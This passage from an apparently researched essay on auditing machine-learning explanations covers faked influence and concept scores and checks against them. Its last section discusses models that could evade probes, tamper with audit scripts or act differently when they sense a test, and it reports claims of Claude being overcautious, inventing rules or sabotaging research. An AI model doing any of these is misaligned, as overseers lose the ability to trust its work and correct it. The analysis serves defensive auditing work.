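| COMPAS | African-American, Caucasian | 24–28 points | 81% |
| Default Credit | Women, men | 2–3 points | 90% |

The Default Credit result means little because there was hardly any gap to hide. On COMPAS, a fidelity of 81% might look suspicious, but imitations trained without a fairness goal weren't much more faithful. Adult Income is the clearest case of a large gap with a convincing explanation.

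An explanation tailored to one group of people usually worked about as well on people the developer hadn't used, so an auditor can't count on it failing there. Making an imitation look fair is an ordinary training problem, and its solution generalises. An imitation could also work for other models. One matched a neural network with 95% fidelity and three other types of model with 93% to 95%.

An auditor can do better by checking how much the explanation could have varied. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest searching all imitations of the model above a chosen fidelity for the least unfair one. If some of these imitations look fair and others unfair, the auditor can't tell from fidelity which to believe. An auditor could test influence rankings the same way, by calculating the highest and lowest share a vendor could receive under defensible settings.

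Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations added after training can never certify fair reasoning. Their survey overstates a result by Anders and colleagues when it calls it an impossibility proof. Anders and colleagues show that, for certain explanation methods, a developer can build models with misleading explanations, and their paper also proposes a modification that resists this.

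The modification removes the part of a gradient that points away from the real data. In the earlier bank example, it turns the manipulated weights for gender, income and taxes (0.9, 400.1 and −1000) into about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03, so gender dominates again. It gives the same three numbers for the honest model. The auditor needs reliable data to do this, because the data determine which directions the modification keeps.

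### Explanations as leads

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that an auditor can use an explanation without trusting it, by treating it as a lead and confirming it by other means.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) work out in *XAudit* how much effort a truthful explanation can save an auditor. The auditor tests whether a hidden linear classifier is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the prediction. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs receive different predictions, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one such difference.

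With a counterfactual explanation, one query is enough to check whether a linear classifier uses a feature. The explanation is the closest input that receives a different prediction. The shortest path to a linear classifier's boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the original input and the counterfactual is proportional to the weights. If the feature has the same value in both, its weight is zero.

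This guarantee assumes that the developer is truthful. Suppose the original bank model, with weights of 0.9 for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 for income, refuses anyone whose weighted sum is negative. A woman with an income of 5 has a sum of −0.4. The closest approved input differs from hers mainly in gender, but the bank can also truthfully tell her that she would have received the loan with an income above 9. That change is about nine times as large, although it sounds more natural as an explanation. The auditor can expose the omission of gender by submitting an application for a man with an income of 5, which the model approves with a sum of 1.4.

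If the explanation points to gender, the auditor can confirm this lead by testing a few pairs of applicants, but if it mentions only income, the auditor has learned nothing about gender and has to test as many pairs as before. A dishonest developer will supply an explanation that leaves out gender, so leads are most valuable when the developer is merely careless or when the auditor calculates the explanation.

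Influence scores can provide leads to training data in the same way. Li et al. (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, transformed data and used the resulting sharp drops in influence scores to identify poisoned training examples, which an attacker had planted to change a model's behaviour. Removing these examples' influence, for instance by retraining without them, effectively eliminated the poisoning in three types of attack on image models. An auditor can confirm a lead through such a removal, so the scores only have to be good enough to suggest what to remove.

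### What queries can settle

*XAudit* calls a property testable if any two models that agree on every input also agree on the property. Sensitivity to gender is testable, but most of the scores discussed here are not, because rescaling a hidden unit can change a gradient-dot score or a classifier-based TCAV score without changing any output. An auditor therefore cannot determine such a score by querying the model, however many queries they make.

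One exception is the difference-of-means TCAV score in the last hidden layer, which an auditor can calculate without the weights by comparing average class outputs. In this case, Bordt and colleagues are right that the explanation is redundant.

An audit can also fail because it has too few queries. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model in some region around one person, so checking it requires other people in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows as the regions shrink.

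In high dimensions the regions can be tiny. If a region covers half of the population on each of 20 independent features, it contains about one person in a million, so the users would need about a million cases before they could expect to find one other person in it. An auditor who may submit invented people can fill the region with them, but then learns only how the rule performs on invented people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't do this audit in typical high-dimensional settings, and that a third-party auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data.

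### Whether the scores fit together

An auditor who suspects that influence scores are invented can test them against one another. In the influence function, the test example enters only through its gradient. Each score is therefore the dot product of that gradient with a vector that belongs to the training example and stays the same for every test example:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top c_z,\qquad c_z=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

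Yadav and colleagues, in their work on manipulating influence scores, build a test from this. For a model with $d$ parameters, the auditor submits $d$ test examples with linearly independent gradients and solves for the vectors $c_z$, which determine the scores on all other test examples. In matrix terms, the table of scores has rank at most $d$. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a training example scores 3 on a test example with gradient $(1,0)$ and −1 on one with gradient $(0,1)$. Its score on a test example with gradient $(2,1)$ must then be $2\times3-1=5$. If the developer reports 4, at least one of the three scores is false.

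The auditor needs the model's weights to calculate the gradients, but doesn't need the training data. The number of queries is proportional to the number of features only if the model has few classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 2,048 features and ten classes, so the test would take about 18,000 images, nearly twice as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

The auditor can use far fewer queries by submitting the same picture once with each possible label. With the usual classification loss, the gradients for the different labels add up to zero when weighted by the model's probabilities, so the scores weighted the same way must also add up to zero. If a two-class model gives the labels probabilities of 80% and 20%, a training example that scores −1 with the first label must score 4 with the second. This rule also holds for deep networks and for gradient-dot scores, and the auditor needs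 only the probabilities to check it.

Both versions of the test miss simple frauds that keep the scores consistent with each other. If the developer multiplies all of one vendor's scores by ten, the scores in the two-parameter example become 30, −10 and 50, which are still consistent. The developer could even report the best training example's scores for a worthless one. Yadav and colleagues claim only that their test detects arbitrary numbers, and they leave more carefully constructed false scores to future work.

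An auditor who has some of the training data can catch this multiplication because the formula is symmetric. The score of example A when B is the test example must equal the score of B when A is the test example, and multiplying only A's scores by ten breaks this equality. But none of these tests detects an altered model, because the scores calculated from it are all consistent.

### Whether the model is at a minimum

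Yadav and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as the influence function assumes. If it is, the average training gradient plus the gradient of any penalty on large weights should be zero. To check this, the auditor needs the weights, the training data and the exact loss, including any such penalty.

For logistic regression with such a penalty, this gradient also limits how far the developer could have moved the weights. If the loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, then

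$$\text{distance from the minimum}\;\le\;\frac{\text{length of the gradient}}{\mu}$$

In the one-parameter example, the curvature is 1 and the gradient of the manipulated model is 2, so the model is at most 2 from the minimum. This bound equals the actual distance, since the manipulated model predicts 5 and the unmanipulated model predicts 3. The smallest radius Yadav and colleagues tried in their attack was 0.05. If the curvature is at least 0.01, a gradient shorter than 0.0005 would rule out a shift of that size.

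The developer must not be able to choose the loss afterwards. A model that predicts 5 is at the minimum of a loss that gives more weight to the larger training numbers, and a scaled model may be close to the minimum under a stronger penalty. The test also can't reveal samples that a vendor altered before training, since an honestly trained model is at a minimum for its training data, altered or not.

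Deep networks are seldom at a minimum, so the auditor could compare the gradient with those of unmanipulated training runs, but a manipulated network's gradient might fall within their range. Hidden-unit rescaling passes the test even at an exact minimum, because a zero gradient stays zero. If the training loss penalizes squared weights, however, the auditor can detect the rescaling. At a minimum of such a loss, a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, and rescaling makes them unequal.

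### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Yadav and colleagues propose that developers use such proofs to show that the released weights result from running the stated training procedure on a particular dataset. The auditor would see neither the data nor the intermediate steps.

A valid proof would rule out the retraining attack, scaling and hidden-unit rescaling, because all three depart from the stated procedure. Unlike the minimum test, it would work for a network whose training stopped early. It wouldn't cover the influence scores unless the developer also proved that calculation, and it wouldn't show whether the data was good.

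The main obstacle is that proving a training step takes far more computation than performing it, which is a serious problem for large models. For a small linear classifier, the auditor can often retrain the model with less computation than the developer would need to produce a proof. Proofs are therefore most attractive for small models trained on data that an auditor isn't allowed to see, such as medical records.

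Proofs also don't stop a developer from selecting among honest runs, since every such run has a valid proof. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the seed.

### Commitment before the results

A developer can commit to a dataset without publishing it by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The same works for the training code, the settings of the influence calculation and the probe set. The order of events matters:

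1. The developer publishes the hashes before training.
2. The auditor draws the random seed.
3. The developer trains the model and calculates the scores.
4. The auditor inspects the files, checks them against the hashes and repeats some or all of the work.

Having the developer commit to its settings in advance partly answers the objection that many settings are defensible. The auditor only has to argue that the developer chose a damping of 0.01 before knowing which vendor it would favour, not that 0.01 is correct.

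As with the pools of pictures, a developer can defeat this by running private trials beforehand. A new seed removes the advantage of a lucky run, but a layer or damping value that favours the developer may do so for every seed. The auditor can reduce the problem by drawing the settings at random from an agreed list, or by reporting the scores for the whole list. A commitment also doesn't make the data representative. Aïvodji and colleagues point to earlier work in which a developer could present a biased sample of its data as evidence of fairness, and such a sample would still have a valid hash.

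Audits of large models often begin after training, so the auditor has to rely on logs and saved checkpoints, and the developer may have kept only those from the run it released. The developer can still commit to the probe set and settings for any scores it hasn't yet calculated, but the auditor can't know which scores the developer has already calculated.

### The auditor's own examples and calculations

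An auditor can calculate new scores instead of relying on the developer's. For influence scores, the auditor needs the weights and the training data. For concept scores, the auditor needs their own probe set and either the weights or, for the last layer, the raw outputs. The auditor then chooses the examples, layers and settings instead of the developer, and can catch any invented scores, including those multiplied by ten.

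If the developer won't release the weights, it could run the auditor's pictures through the network and return the activations and gradients. But then the auditor has to trust those numbers. The output test for the last layer partly checks them, since the sensitivity calculated from the activations and gradients must match the sensitivity calculated from the outputs.

Recalculation doesn't help if the developer has altered the model itself, because even a correct calculation then gives a misleading score. The auditor should therefore choose methods that withstand the known alterations, such as a difference-of-means CAV, which withstands rescaling. The random-rescaling test described earlier can help rule out hidden-unit rescaling, but not fine-tuning.

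### Removing what the explanation points to

An auditor can test an explanation most directly by removing the data or concept it identifies and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Removing training data requires retraining the model without the identified examples, while a concept can be removed by editing the inputs. *XAudit* gives the example of a lung-cancer model that may rely on pen marks on X-rays. The auditor could submit the same X-rays with and without the marks. This requires only the ability to query the model.

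Training is noisy, so an auditor who retrains the model without the named data also needs runs with that data for comparison. Suppose accuracy varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and removing the named data lowers it by 1 point. That drop is only 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference in mean accuracy with one run each way, but 4 times with eight runs each way. The auditor should also retrain without a random set of similar examples, as Dai and colleagues did, to see whether the named examples matter more than others.

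A clear change confirms the lead, whatever the developer's motives. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another vendor's copy of the same data can make up for what the auditor removed. Editing pictures can also introduce new differences, such as a blurred patch where the pen mark used to be.

If a developer's ranking falsely puts a favoured vendor's poor data first, removing those data should expose the false claim. But if the explanation leaves out a harmful dataset, the auditor has no reason to remove it, and would have to recalculate the ranking or remove groups of data at random to find it.

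### The access that each check requires

| Check | Access | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of influence scores | Scores for chosen test examples, plus probabilities or weights | Arbitrary false scores | False scores that follow the formula, altered models |
| Minimum of the loss | Weights, training data, exact loss | Retrained linear models | Vendors' altered samples, many changes to deep networks |
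| Proof of training | A proof from the developer, and hashes of the data and code | Departures from the stated training | Vendors' altered samples, selection among runs |
| Prior commitment | Hashes from before training, later the files | Choices made after seeing the results | Choices based on private trials |
| Own examples and calculations | Weights, and training data for influence scores | False scores, doctored probe sets | Models altered to change their scores |
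| Removal or editing | Training data and computing power, or queries | False claims about what matters | Whatever the explanation leaves out |

Access to the weights alone helps an auditor check concept scores more than influence scores, because the auditor can collect new examples of a concept, such as photographs of stripes, but can't recreate the training data. Access to the training data helps most because the auditor can then retrain the model. Complete logs and checkpoints also provide information about runs that the developer didn't release.

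The law currently offers more help with access than with explanations. Bordt and colleagues read an early draft of the European Union's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent, without clearly requiring explanations in the technical sense. The final Act's duties for such systems won't apply before December 2027, but the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model and request access to it, including to source code. In the United States, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors at the companies that signed it. The Act doesn't prescribe influence or concept scores, and public descriptions of the accord don't mention them. An auditor who wanted to use such scores under either arrangement would do better to request the weights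 and training data than the developer's own figures.

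## When the audited model could influence its own audit

An auditor who has the weights and the training data no longer depends on the developer's figures. But the audited model may have affected both the weights and the data, because large language models now generate some of their own training data and write much of their developers' code. The table lists the five inputs that can alter an influence or concept score. For each input, it separates what a model could do from what people have observed.

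| Input | How a model could affect it | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Its outputs become training data, or it prepares the data | Routine in reinforcement learning |
| Trained model | Training rewards a good score | An effect with other readings of hidden layers |
| Probe set | It writes or picks the examples | No known tampering |
| Test inputs | It recognises a test and responds differently | Models say they suspect a test |
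| Estimator settings | It writes or debugs the script | A model debugged the tools for its own evaluation |

There appears to be no published case of a model changing influence or concept scores on its own initiative. But most of these routes don't require intent, because training pressure and ordinary mistakes can also distort the scores.

### Scores that enter training

Suppose a developer wants a hiring model to ignore gender, and adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model's sensitivity to gender, as measured with a CAV. Training will tend towards whichever change lowers the measured sensitivity with the least loss of accuracy. That change may remove the model's reliance on gender, or it may shift that reliance somewhere the CAV doesn't detect it.

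For example, suppose two units in the last hidden layer each have an average activation of 1 for men and 0 for women, and the output is their sum. Men then score 2 points higher on average. The second unit is much noisier, so a classifier CAV for "man" points almost entirely along the first. Penalising sensitivity along this CAV pushes the first unit's outgoing weight to 0. If the hiring decisions in the training data favoured men, the ordinary loss pushes the second unit's weight up to compensate. If that weight reaches 2, men still score 2 points higher on average, but the measured sensitivity is close to zero.

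A difference-of-means CAV would do better here. Its sensitivity in the last layer equals the gap in average output between the two groups, so the penalty would have to close that gap, at least for the people in the probe set.

Researchers have found that language models trained against detectors that read their hidden layers can learn to escape detection while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this with influence or TCAV scores. The timestamp experiment by Pahde and colleagues comes closest, because penalising a classifier CAV left most of the network's reliance on the timestamp in place.

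The same pressure can arise even when the loss includes no audit score, if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes the audit. If each adjustment has a 2% chance of removing the model's reliance on gender and a 6% chance of only hiding it from the score, the first adjustment that passes is three times as likely to have hidden the reliance as to have removed it.

Researchers already use influence scores to choose training data. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to filter out harmful records during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The filter made training more efficient and improved the final models. But a developer who later cited the absence of harmful records in the ranking as evidence of good data would only be describing what the filter had done.

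The remedy is to keep the audit's scores out of training. The developer can train against some concept scores if the auditor uses others, calculated with a different probe set and preferably at other layers. The auditor should also limit the number of submissions and report them all. If an audit misses a problem 5% of the time and a developer submits ten variants of a faulty model, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the misses are independent.

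This separation is hard to maintain. An auditor who finds that a model relies on gender has to tell the developer, who will try to correct it, so the next audit needs new examples. Examples the auditor publishes may also end up in a later model's training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section of about three pages on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting", which means optimising for a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

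### Data that the model generates

In reinforcement learning, a training item changes the model's parameters directly, and the changed model then generates different training data in later rounds. Influence functions, TracIn and Shapley values measure only the direct effect, because they assume that removing one item leaves the other data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that ignoring the indirect effect can give an item's estimated influence the wrong sign.

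In a version of Rege's example, a model chooses between two styles of answer, A and B, and always receives a reward of 1. Each reward makes the chosen style more likely, and has a larger effect if that style was unlikely. The model starts with a 25% probability of choosing A. It happens to choose A, and the reward raises the probability to 50%. It then chooses again and learns from the second reward with a larger step. The table gives the final probability of A.

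| | First reward counted | First reward left out |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice is A | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Second choice is B | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Average over the original second choices (half are A) | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Average if the model chooses again | 50.0% | 26.7% |

With the later data held fixed, leaving out the first reward raises the final probability of A by 1.1 points, because the second reward then pushes harder towards A or less hard towards B. An influence score that assumes fixed data would therefore count a reward for A as evidence against A. But without that reward, the model would have chosen A only a quarter of the time in the second round, and the final probability would have been 23.3 points lower. (Rege's text explains the reversal with a reward of zero, which wouldn't change this model at all. The proof uses a rewarded choice, as here.)

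In general, the influence of an item is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{influence with later data fixed}]+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

where $c$ runs over all the ways the later data could have turned out, $F(c)$ is the resulting value of the final model, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes as the item gets more weight. For an ordinary fixed dataset, $\dot Q$ is zero and the second term disappears.

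In the example, an auditor can calculate the second term from the logs. Without the first reward, the model would have chosen A with a probability of 25% instead of 50%, so the auditor weights the logs in which it chose A by 0.5 and the others by 1.5. The weighted average is the correct 26.7%. Rege proves that this works when the model affects later data only through its own choices, which he calls the action-only class. The auditor must know the training procedure and the probability of each choice, and the original model must have had some chance of making every choice that the altered model could make. The auditor must also be able to calculate the final model's value from the logged data.

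Even then, the proof assumes that the auditor knows how likely each possible continuation was, while a developer has usually logged only one. The weights also multiply over successive outputs. If the altered model would have been 10% more likely to produce each of 100 later outputs, their combined weight would be about 14,000, so a few heavily weighted logs would dominate the average.

Outside the action-only class, even unlimited logs may not be enough to determine a training item's effect. Suppose people who hear that a model has improved at coding bring it more coding questions, and the logs don't record why they came. Now consider two possible worlds where, with an early training item included, 50% of the questions are about coding and the logs look the same. Leaving the item out would have lowered that share to 2% in one world and raised it to 98% in the other, so the item has opposite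 effects. Rege's proof uses a pair of worlds like these.

It is uncertain how much the second channel matters in practice. Rege proves that the error from ignoring it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no choice is almost certain or almost impossible. Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots by removing groups of records, letting the retrained model collect new data, and comparing the results with predictions.

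| Correlation with the measured effect | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Direct channel only, followed through later training | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both channels | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the second channel made almost no difference, but neither version predicted the effects well (the correlation was about 0.2). The test also covered only two rounds of training, so the changed model could collect different data only once.

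*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) takes a narrower approach, scoring each record only by its effect within a single round, during which the data are fixed. This avoids the problem of later data but can miss a record's lasting effect. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run.

An auditor who needs the full effect can go back to a saved checkpoint, leave out the item, and let the model generate the later data again. In the example with styles A and B, 100 reruns with the item and 100 without it would measure the 23-point effect with a standard error of about 6 points. For a large language model, such reruns are feasible only for a few groups of items. The developer can't publish a hash of the whole dataset before training, because much of the data doesn't exist yet, so it can commit only to the starting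 data and the procedure for generating the rest.

### Models that prepare data and run audits

Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models write 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was over 80%. In September, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. It used its own models to rate the research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

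Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, as Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could interfere with the tools that measure its capabilities. The model had an opportunity to affect its own evaluation, but this case is not evidence that it did.

A model that writes an audit script could reverse the influence ranking by dropping the minus sign from the influence formula. Published papers already differ on that sign, so deliberate tampering could look like an ordinary bug. Manipulating the choice of layer, damping or non-concept examples would attract even less attention.

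The auditor can first run the script on cases with known answers. In the one-parameter example, the training number 6 must come out as helpful for a test number of 4. For concept scores, the auditor can use a small network built to rely on stripes. These tests catch accidental errors, but a script could in principle behave differently on the test cases, so for high-stakes audits someone should also write a second version independently. Asking the same model for both versions gives less protection, because it may repeat its mistakes.

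A model that prepares training data may have more power over the result. Luo and colleagues made language models more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions by rewriting the answers in selected fine-tuning examples. Rewriting examples also affected the refusal of unsafe requests more than reweighting them did. The researchers chose and rewrote the examples deliberately, so their work shows how much influence a person or model writing the data could have.

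Some users have accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research. Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera* reports one company head's claim that Claude resisted attempts to use ethnicity and skin colour as inputs to a matching model. Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work. It says it limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities, and that Claude sometimes becomes too cautious and sticks to rules it made up during a long task. None of the reported accusations concerns influence or concept scores. But even if Anthropic is right, a model could do an audit task badly or add its own restrictions without intending to deceive the auditor.

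### What developers report in 2026

Developers' safety reports use interpretability, but the best-documented examples involve methods other than influence functions and TCAV. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 names three. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Attribution graphs trace how internal features affect one another and the output. Sparse autoencoders are networks that find features, which are directions in a hidden layer, without a probe set. Not needing a probe set removes one input that someone could alter, but a person or a model still has to interpret the features.

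Influence functions might help with another part of these assessments, the review of training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes such a review, and an influence ranking could suggest which data to read first. Anthropic had already scaled influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, by outside researchers, proposes a similar use: tracing a harmful answer to training documents to see whether it came from propaganda, euphemistic news coverage or a lack of data.

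The Sonnet 5 system card and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) each include Claude's review of the assessment. A favourable review is weak evidence, because a model that was hiding something would also approve of an assessment that had missed it. A specific criticism is more useful, since people can check it whatever the model's motives.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models favour their own work when grading. As hugobowne summarises in *Section 4b*, telling Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the rating they gave it by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable preference. The newer models' response to the label is reassuring, but the test didn't cover whether a model would recognise its own work without a label, or how it would behave when writing an audit script.

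The August report lists as a limitation that models may be better at acting covertly, and more often aware of being evaluated, than Anthropic believes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

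The same awareness could affect a concept score, because the score depends on how the model processes the test inputs. Suppose a hiring model favours men on every real application. An auditor gives it 200 invented applications, but 150 of them look like a test, so the model processes them differently and does not favour men on them. The TCAV score for "man" would then be 1 on the real applications and 0.25 on the invented ones. Nobody appears to have measured such a difference, but an auditor with access to past applications could measure it by calculating the score on both sets.
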